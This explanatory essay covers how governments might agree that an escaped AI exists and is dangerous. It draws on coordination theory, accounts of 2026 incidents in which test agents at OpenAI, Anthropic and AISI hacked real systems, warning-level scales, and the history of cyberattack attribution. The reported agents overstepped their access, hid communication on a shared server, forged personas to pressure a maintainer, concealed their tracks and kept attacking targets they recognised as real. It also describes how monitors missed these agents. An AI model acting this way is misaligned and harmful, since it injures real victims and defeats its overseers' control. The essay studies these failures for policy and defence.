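# Building political consensus that an escaped AI exists and is dangerous

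## What has to be agreed, and by whom

An escaped AI is an AI system that its operators cannot reliably stop and that keeps acting on computers they did not authorise. It could run copies of itself in several countries at once, so governments, AI companies and network operators might all have to act within days of one another to stop it. They would first have to believe that it exists and is dangerous. Several older subjects bear on how to convince them in time, including the attribution of cyberattacks, arms control, and the theory of how groups manage or fail to act together.

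In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise on this problem four times, with players taking the parts of senior US national security officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in game time, the players learned that the attacks were the work of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

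The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. But the organisers told the players who was responsible at the start of the second turn, and every player was on the American side. A real administration would have to work out who was responsible for itself and then convince Beijing.

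### Four claims

Suppose that Washington has worked it out, and announces that an AI is attacking servers in several countries on its own. Another government that is deciding whether to help has four claims to accept:

1. An AI system is acting outside human control. No state or criminal group is directing it.
2. It is a particular system, with a known or unknown developer, so that responders can tell what to look for and on which machines.
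3. It is dangerous enough to justify costly measures, such as disconnecting data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.
4. Other governments accept all this too, and will act on it.

A government can accept some of these and reject others. It might agree that an AI has escaped but consider it only a nuisance, or agree that it is dangerous but suspect that it belongs to the country raising the alarm. It might also be privately certain of everything about the AI and still do nothing, because it doubts that other governments will act. More forensic work on the servers would not remove that doubt.

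The vocabulary is also a source of disagreement. The usual term in law and policy is "loss of control", which covers not only escape but any event in which people can no longer direct, limit or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently. The AI agents that left their test environment in July 2026 fall under it, although people later shut them down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no agreement. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Two governments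 could therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still dispute whether it was a loss of control. The British government commissioned RAND to study such emergencies. According to the House of Lords Library, one of the main recommendations in the resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), was that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection.

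Stix and colleagues drew on twelve scenarios in the literature to propose three degrees of loss of control, ranked by how much harm is done and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. International agreement matters mostly for the bounded kind, because an operator can usually end a deviation without foreign help and nobody would be left to reach an agreement after an extinction. But a bounded event may look like a deviation in its first days, when it would be easiest to contain.

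### A sufficient coalition

One state's belief may not be enough, because copies can keep running wherever nobody acts. Leading AI models already run across several data centres, as Vox pointed out. A rogue system trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. If ten countries host copies and nine clear their machines, the copies in the tenth can spread back, so the nine would have gone through a full shutdown and gained only some time.

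One state could in principle take some measures alone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of a specialised AI against the rogue one. But the pulse and the shutdown would affect countries that had not agreed to them, and a country that did not believe an AI had escaped would have good reason to see either as an attack. A state that acted alone would therefore still need to persuade others, perhaps at a worse time.

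Consensus here means agreement among enough governments and organisations to carry out an effective response. It need not be unanimous, since a country with few computers can dissent without weakening the response much, though a single large cloud company may be indispensable.

The coalition should include the developer, if anyone can identify it, because its staff know the system best. Players in the RAND exercise noted that most people with the skill to analyse an AI model work in private companies. The coalition should also include cloud and network operators, because they own the machines. The players expected the US government to see little of the AI's behaviour unless the owners of affected networks shared what they saw. Operators may have reasons to keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has proposed making cloud companies legally liable for escaped AIs that run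 on their hardware, to give the companies a reason to look for them.

Among states, the United States and China matter most, because both have leading AI developers and very large data centres, and either could ruin a response by mistaking it for hostile action by the other. Other states with large data centres come next. Which of them matter depends on where the copies are, and nobody may know that at the start, so no government can list them all in advance. The people whose services are disrupted also have to accept the response. They may put up with a day without payments or phone service on a minister's word, but probably not a month.

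### The same evidence, different conclusions

Even honest and competent governments can look at one body of evidence and come away with different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. In its odds form it reads:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

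In a hypothetical case, investigators find that the attacking software rewrote itself on thousands of machines within seconds of each defensive move. Everyone agrees that this is 20 times more probable if an AI is acting alone than if people are directing the attack. Government A had put the odds of an escaped AI at 1 to 9, or 10%, and now puts them at 20 to 9, or about 69%. Government B had put the odds at 1 to 999, and now puts them at 20 to 999, or about 2%. Neither has made a mistake; they differ because they started from different odds. A second, independent finding of the same strength would bring B to 29%, and a third to 89%. Evidence can therefore overcome a sceptical starting point, but B needs three findings to pass the level A reached after one, and each takes time to produce.

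Could the two governments close the gap by talking? *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different information. Common knowledge means that both know the fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

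Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four, so each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. The theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised numbers, but it may take several rounds. A government that announces "high confidence" but keeps its data secret puts its listeners in much the same position.

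Rival governments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. A and B in the example above have different priors, and Aumann's two people reach common knowledge by telling each other their numbers and trusting the answers. Aumann granted that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. One explanation he mentions, from the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that people may disregard unpleasant information, and news of an escaped AI would certainly be unpleasant.

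### Why everyone knowing is not enough

Common knowledge matters for action as well as for belief. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of it in *Convention* (1969), to explain how people coordinate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out, Lewis held that people don't need to think through an endless series of "she knows that he knows", which nobody could do. A public event is enough, provided that everyone perceives it, can tell that the others perceive it too, and can count on them to draw the same conclusion. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because what a group holds in common this way may be false. Governments could therefore come to share a belief in an escaped AI that does not exist.

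*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) applies the idea to coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. In 1977 the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread, which had not changed for decades, and major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and mixed in cheaper corn flour. Customers could notice the change, but could not tell how many others had noticed. Private intelligence briefings to one government after another might leave each in the same position, aware of the threat but not of who else knew.

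Chwe separates coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each party would rather stay out whatever the others do. Containing an escaped AI could be either. If a state wants to shut down its data centres as long as the others do, it needs assurance that they will. But if it hopes the others will bear the expense, it needs a penalty or a payment, because common knowledge won't persuade it to take part. Chwe notes that getting countries to join in imposing penalties is usually a coordination problem too.

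### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example of how much can go wrong when common knowledge is only slightly incomplete. The game fits two governments, a sender and a receiver, facing a possible escaped AI. Only the sender's investigators can find out whether the AI is real. Beforehand, the chance that it is real is 49%. Each government must either shut down its networks or hold back. The right choice is to shut down if the AI is real and hold back if it isn't. If both choose correctly, each gains 2. If both choose wrongly, each gets 0. If only one shuts down, it loses 4 and the other gets 0.

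When the sender finds an AI, its computer automatically sends a message. The receiver's computer confirms it, the sender's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1 in 100, so the exchange eventually stops. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

- The sender finds no AI. Shutting down could cost it 4 and gain it nothing, so it holds back.
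- The receiver hears nothing. There is a 99% chance that no AI exists and the sender is holding back, so it holds back too.
- The sender finds an AI, sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either the message went astray (a chance of 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099). It is slightly more likely than not that the receiver has heard nothing and will hold back. With 2 to gain and 4 to lose, shutting down is worthwhile only if the receiver is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. The sender holds back.
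- The receiver gets the message, confirms it and hears no more. Both governments now know that the AI is real. But it is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation went astray, which leaves the sender without one and holding back. So the receiver holds back.

The same step repeats however many messages the two governments exchange. After seventeen messages they still act as if they had never communicated, although with common knowledge they could both shut down and gain 2 each.

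Rubinstein thought people would not behave this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys later attempts to explain why. Harvey Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that both players are perfectly rational and commonly know it. If one of them thinks it likely enough that the other will simply act, a few messages suffice. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with probable belief, where everyone believes the fact with at least some probability *p*, believes with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. They found that coordination can succeed if *p* is high enough and the computers send no confirmations. With the payoffs above, a sender whose single message has a 99% chance of arriving, and who expects the receiver to act on it, can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4, or 1.94, from shutting down. Confirmations make coordination harder because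 each one that fails to arrive gives somebody a new reason to hesitate. One announcement that everybody expects everybody else to hear may therefore be more useful than a long series of private assurances.

Who talks to whom also matters. In a model of Chwe's that the encyclopedia works through, each of four parties will act only if at least three act in total. If they are arranged in a square and each talks only to its two neighbours, nobody acts, because each party knows of three that are willing, itself included, but not whether its neighbours also know of three. If three of the four all talk to one another directly, those three act without needing a public event. For a sufficient coalition, that favours having the indispensable governments all meet together. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on Rubinstein's game, extends his result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but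 never all together, roughly as governments would in a round of separate summits.

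## Noticing that an AI is acting outside human control

Before governments can agree that an AI has escaped, somebody has to notice. That could be the company that developed the AI, the victims of its attacks, the operators of the networks and online services it uses, or an intelligence agency, and each would see a different part of the event.

The developer is best placed to notice while the AI runs on the developer's own machines, because it has logs of what its models did and usually their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. But a large developer has far more of these records than its staff can read, and models cheat so often in training and testing that one more case may not stand out. The developer sees much less once an agent moves on to somebody else's servers, and may see nothing if the AI has copied itself there.

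Victims see at most the break-in itself. They may be able to tell from the speed and number of the commands that an AI was at work, but probably not whose it was or whether anyone was directing it.

The operator of a single service tends to see only part of what an AI is doing. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026), which was testing them. They used login details already exposed on the internet, so each service could reasonably have taken them for ordinary customers. They also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, which didn't require breaking into anything.

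An intelligence agency might be able to connect such fragments across companies and borders. But agencies mostly look for hostile states and criminals, and could easily mistake an AI for one of them. They may also be reluctant to publish what they know, because that could reveal their sources. None of the organisations involved in the incidents below credits an intelligence agency with noticing first.

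### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing a model for internal research. Some agents running on it got onto the internet, although they should have had no access. In July they broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. OpenAI asked that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the account of the earlier warnings is largely OpenAI's own.

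The earliest of these warnings came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and other agents using a shared server as a message board to leave notes for one another. Only that team knew at the time, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew in late May". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with a compromise of the same server in July did not know about the message board.

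Perhaps the behaviour looked too ordinary to report. AI models often reward hack, meaning they earn the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer online. The agents in May were looking for files that their tasks required but that they could not reach. Someone who sees models cheat every day could have taken this for a fault in the training set-up.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

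Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, which probably made the alert seem less serious. A port sweep is almost as likely when a hacking test is going to plan as when it has gone wrong, so by itself it is weak evidence of a problem. The message board was stronger evidence, because nobody had set it up for the agents. But the hacking test seemed to explain everything, which may have discouraged the responders from looking further. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, but OpenAI didn't find out until 5 July.

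By then the agents had overloaded the server and crashed it. Responders took it offline, closed the holes they knew about, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

This time the staff believed that something was wrong, but they saw it as a server problem and repaired the server. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. On-call staff found the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it. The information only had to pass between people at one company, and nobody had an obvious reason to hide it.

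The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of its machines, and they kept going until 13 July. Hugging Face detected them that week. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the language model it uses to sort security alerts had helped pick out the intrusion.

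Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents avoided much of the damage that normally alerts a victim, because they sent destructive commands to the cloud systems only as simulations. Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

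Hugging Face was right that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model the agent ran on. It described an "attacker" who had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. A reader would have concluded that someone had directed an AI to attack Hugging Face, but nobody had. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and still had not worked out that the AI was acting outside human control.

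OpenAI had also heard the news. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, its own agents were still attacking its research network.

A monitoring tool exposed the agents on 19 July by flagging unusual requests from accounts linked to the shared server. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI told the public the next day. It was lucky to get the alert, because the activity that triggered it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert.

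The statement of 21 July came eight weeks after 26 May. It described an anomaly that OpenAI's security team had discovered internally, but it left out the alerts of June and early July. A government relying on it would have thought OpenAI's defences were better than they were. OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August and set out the full sequence of events three weeks later. The company had reported that the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down one more version that it had missed.

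OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' chains of thought, and thinks the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is only partly reassuring, since an alert did reach staff two weeks before the breach and they let the test continue. A new rule that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false seems more useful. But pausing a test only delays some of a company's research, and governments would find it much harder to accept such a rule for data centres that hospitals use.

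### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's statement prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests, the models had access and attacked real organisations.

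In four of the runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

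The model's developer, two of its victims and the operator of PyPI had each come into contact with the problem without recognising it. In all four runs against the first company, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, and carried on. Anthropic had that text on file but found it only in July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the package, but its staff learned of the incident behind it from Anthropic.

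Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it took about a day to find that its models had hacked real systems during testing. It later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, which brought the number of cases to four, all in tests from the same supplier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta also reported such hacking by its models after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One company's public admission seems to have done more to expose these incidents than several months of routine monitoring.

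The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident sooner. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A single agent took most of the 19 during one long effort, so they should not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

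AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI has not been able to establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional. That uncertainty alone might well lead governments to disagree about the danger, because an agent that means to deceive real people is more alarming than one that is confused about whether its situation is real.

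AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its alert came from general security monitoring, as did OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July. Such tools flag unusual traffic, so an AI that kept its traffic normal might not set them off.

### Levels of warning

How worried should a government be by incidents like these? Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed a scale in February, before any of them became public. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They borrowed their method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what signs would precede a threat and then watch for them. An "indicator" is a kind of behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. There are seven indicators:

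- Scheming: covertly pursuing goals that its operators do not share, while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or situations, or working on its own operators.
- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preserving behaviour: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help that it is not allowed to have.
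- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is the wrong one in a new situation.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually moving away from what its operators want as they keep using and updating it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found evidence of all seven indications in existing research and incidents. The warning level therefore depends on where they appear, how often, and in what combination.

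| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; growing frequency or sophistication |
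| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures no longer work; harm on a large scale |

On 6 August, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases at level 2 because the agents had acted on systems in real use, not only inside a test, and because all three cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. IST also noted that in all three cases some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

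One could argue for a level other than 2. All the agents were taking part in tests, and level 1 covers controlled tests. But IST found two indicators in the OpenAI case and three in the AISI case, where it added deception and manipulation. The scale lists two indicators in the same system under level 3 and three in a single case under level 4. The AISI agent also tried to cover its tracks, which sounds like the concealment under level 4. However, level 4 starts with widespread incidents, and six runs in 141,006 are hardly widespread. IST does not say how many of a level's signs must be present. Level 2 seems a fair reading of how rare the cases were, though it gives little weight to how bad the AISI case was.

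The levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene, according to IST's *Q&A*. But governments could disagree about the level of an incident, or about whether it was a loss of control at all. An AI that its operators could not stop would belong at level 5, but a warning by then would be of little use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that even at level 4, such systems may already be in use on a large scale. A warning would have to come at level 2 or 3 to leave much time, and the evidence at those levels is thinner and easier to dispute. Methods for getting that evidence may also be improving too slowly. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

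### Counting incidents

Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. IST pointed out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, so it was better equipped than most victims would be.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, recorded more than 300 AI loss of control incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year to late August, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In some, AI systems allegedly posed as the people in charge of them or imitated a user's writing style to grant themselves consent. Most incidents did no significant harm, but the researchers found severe signs of deception in a growing share.

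The figures are based on public posts on X, and the researchers caution that these give only a partial picture. Some posts may be mistaken or exaggerated. People probably also post more about misbehaving AI when it is in the news, as it was in the second half of July, and more people may have been using AI agents. The count alone therefore cannot establish that AI systems became harder to control between June and July, though the rise could mean that they did.

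Searching X is also a poor way to find the kind of incident that matters most here, because an escaped AI might have no user to post a complaint. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI agents were all working in tests, where no ordinary user was watching.

Other counts are far lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, got out of tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A minister could correctly quote either the 1,600 or the 44, depending on whether they wanted to act.

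Governments can also mistake one count for several. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database of AI incidents, whose contents it does not treat as its official view. An AI-generated entry there, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), gives the July figure as "over 300 real-world incidents". A government that saw both this entry and the press reports might think it had two independent findings, when both rest on the same posts. The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, which would give it better material than posts on X.

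## Showing that an AI is responsible, and not a state or criminals

Hugging Face could tell from its logs that an AI had attacked it, but it assumed that somebody had sent the AI. Governments facing a larger attack would have to settle whether somebody had sent the AI before they could agree on a response. Attribution is a finding about who or what carried out an attack, stated with a degree of confidence. Investigators have attributed cyberattacks to states and criminals since the 1990s and have become fairly good at it, but most of their methods depend on people being behind the attack.

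### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), a widely used account of attribution, divides the work into three levels. Technical investigators establish how the attack happened, operational analysts determine what kind of operation it was, and senior analysts and political leaders judge who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain at each higher level. Investigators can often tell from a log how an intruder got in, but rarely what the intruder wanted.

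An investigation usually starts with a small sign of intrusion, such as traffic to a known malicious address. Investigators then reconstruct which commands the intruder ran and what it looked for. One espionage program searched its victims' computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", terms of little use to a credit card thief. Timing can also help. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems were active during office hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. But an attacker can easily fake both working hours and the language settings on the computer that produced the malware.

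Tools and infrastructure are often better evidence, because attackers reuse them to save effort. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important modules with a later spying program, Duqu. Those modules were not in general circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs. The match would have been very weak evidence if the shared code had been common among hackers. The value of a server as evidence depends on how the attacker got it. A rented server comes with registration records, and one that the attacker owns may lead investigators to a physical address, but a hijacked server leads them only to another victim of the attacker.

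Analysts also ask who could have carried out the attack and who would have wanted to. Stuxnet exploited four or five zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's makers), and its developers must have tested it on the same model of centrifuge that Iran used. Very few governments could have done that. Motive is harder to establish. Rid and Buchanan note that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at a major one, or an accident by an intruder who was only looking around.

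The strongest attributions tend to draw on intelligence from outside the victim's network. After foreign spies got into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. In another case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's nickname to an online photo album. Military hats and a recognisable building in the photos led the researcher to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

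Analysts then have to state their confidence in words such as "likely" or "almost certainly", and political leaders have to decide whether to publish the finding. Publishing may expose sources, but Rid and Buchanan argue that it also makes the finding more credible, lets outsiders improve on it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace. Journalists took this as an accusation against Iran, though he had offered no evidence for one. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers was much more specific about names, victims and dates, but it also left out most of the forensic detail.

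Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much effort to put into it and when the result is good enough to act on. They also warn that in a serious crisis, political events may move faster than the investigation. That would be a particular danger with an escaped AI.

### Who believed the findings

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published stolen emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. Within a month, the FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* blamed North Korea on three grounds. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in specific lines of code and in how it encrypted and deleted data. It contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean systems.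 The attackers' tools also resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI held back other evidence to protect its sources.

Many private experts doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony. An executive at the security firm Norse said it was very hard to pin an attack on anyone within days, HotHardware reported. In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers "got sloppy" when they emailed threats to Sony and sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Korea used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015). Comey said the doubters "don't have the facts that I have."

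That was true, but it gave them no way to check. The security specialist Brian Honan told The Christian Science Monitor that the link was still too weak. Another expert, in SC Magazine's *FBI shares info on Sony hack*, wondered whether the attackers had exposed the addresses by mistake or on purpose. Some sceptics preferred to blame a disgruntled insider or independent hackers, according to Talking Points Memo's *FBI Director Offers New Clues Accusing North Korea Of Sony Hack*, and North Korea denied the accusation.

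The New York Times reported later that month that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since before the attack, which would explain both Comey's confidence and the secrecy. Countries that learn how investigators traced them can hide better next time, according to a passage quoted by Just Security, a website on national security law. The United States charged a North Korean programmer in 2018, almost four years after the attack, and published a long complaint that traced the email and social media accounts the attackers used.

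An attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea soon showed that the sceptics were right to worry about planted evidence. During the opening ceremony, malware now called Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Wi-Fi, the website and the ticketing system. Researchers at various companies found traces that pointed to North Korea, China and Russia. The best clue seemed to be a block of hidden data that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a finished program. It was identical to the block in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky noticed that the block described an older version of the tools than the one the programmer had used. Somebody had copied it from Lazarus's malware to implicate the group.

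Within weeks, American officials were telling reporters that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. The formal accusation came in October 2020, when the United States charged six GRU officers and Britain blamed the GRU on the same day. Russia denied it. Kaspersky caught the forgery because the forgers had overlooked one inconsistency. An AI trained on published accounts of such mistakes might not make them.

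The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread through an update to accounting software. Within hours it reached companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. The malware demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not get their files back. This suggested that the attackers wanted to destroy data and were only pretending to be criminals. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. Britain, the United States and several of their allies blamed Russia in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, in coordinated statements that included very little technical evidence. The Kremlin dismissed the accusations as Russophobic.

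The SolarWinds case shows that officials in the same government may disagree about who carried out an attack. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had tampered with updates to SolarWinds' network software, which went to as many as 18,000 organisations. The US secretary of state blamed Russia. A day later President Trump suggested that it might have been China. In January the main American security agencies described the attack as "likely Russian in origin", and in April 2021, under a new president, the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions. Britain and other allies backed the finding. The head of the Russian service told the BBC that his service was not responsible.

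In 2023 the United States and its closest intelligence partners accused China of hacking American infrastructure through a group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The group used tools that were already on its victims' machines, which left investigators little code to compare with other attacks, and sent its traffic through hijacked home and office routers. The accusers emphasized the targets, which included water and power systems with few secrets worth stealing, and concluded that China was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict. China denied this, and in 2024 its national computer virus centre published three reports claiming that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang, that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to win larger budgets, and that the United States planted foreign-language traces in its own hacking tools. According to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese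 officials indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting with American officials in December 2024.

Allied governments seem to have accepted these findings mainly because they had victims and analysts of their own and had long shared intelligence with the accuser. Private experts had no such access and wanted technical details they could check. Edwards (2017) cites the Sony hack as a case in which they stayed sceptical until the FBI provided more of them.

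Nothing has ever persuaded an accused government to admit responsibility in public. A guilty government already knows what it did, so it has reasons other than a lack of evidence for denying it. This would cause trouble if an escaped AI carried out an attack and Washington wrongly accused Beijing. Beijing's truthful denial would sound much like the false denials of guilty governments, so it would be almost worthless as evidence.

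### Clues that an AI leaves

An AI leaves some traces that a human hacker would not. A post-mortem on the Hugging Face attack by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists many actions running in parallel, pointless repetition, and log entries that the AI had hallucinated. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, wrote on the website of SANS, a security training institute, that the attack ran for about four days without the pauses that people need. Investigators also had to work through long passages of agents talking to themselves. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell whether bits of code came from the hacking test or were real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder.

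Such traces are good evidence that an AI carried out an operation, but much weaker evidence that nobody directed it to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work and people stepping in for a few decisions. A victim would have seen many of the same signs that an escaped AI acting alone would leave. OpenAI expects hostile groups to copy the methods of its own runaway agents, which would make these signs even less distinctive.

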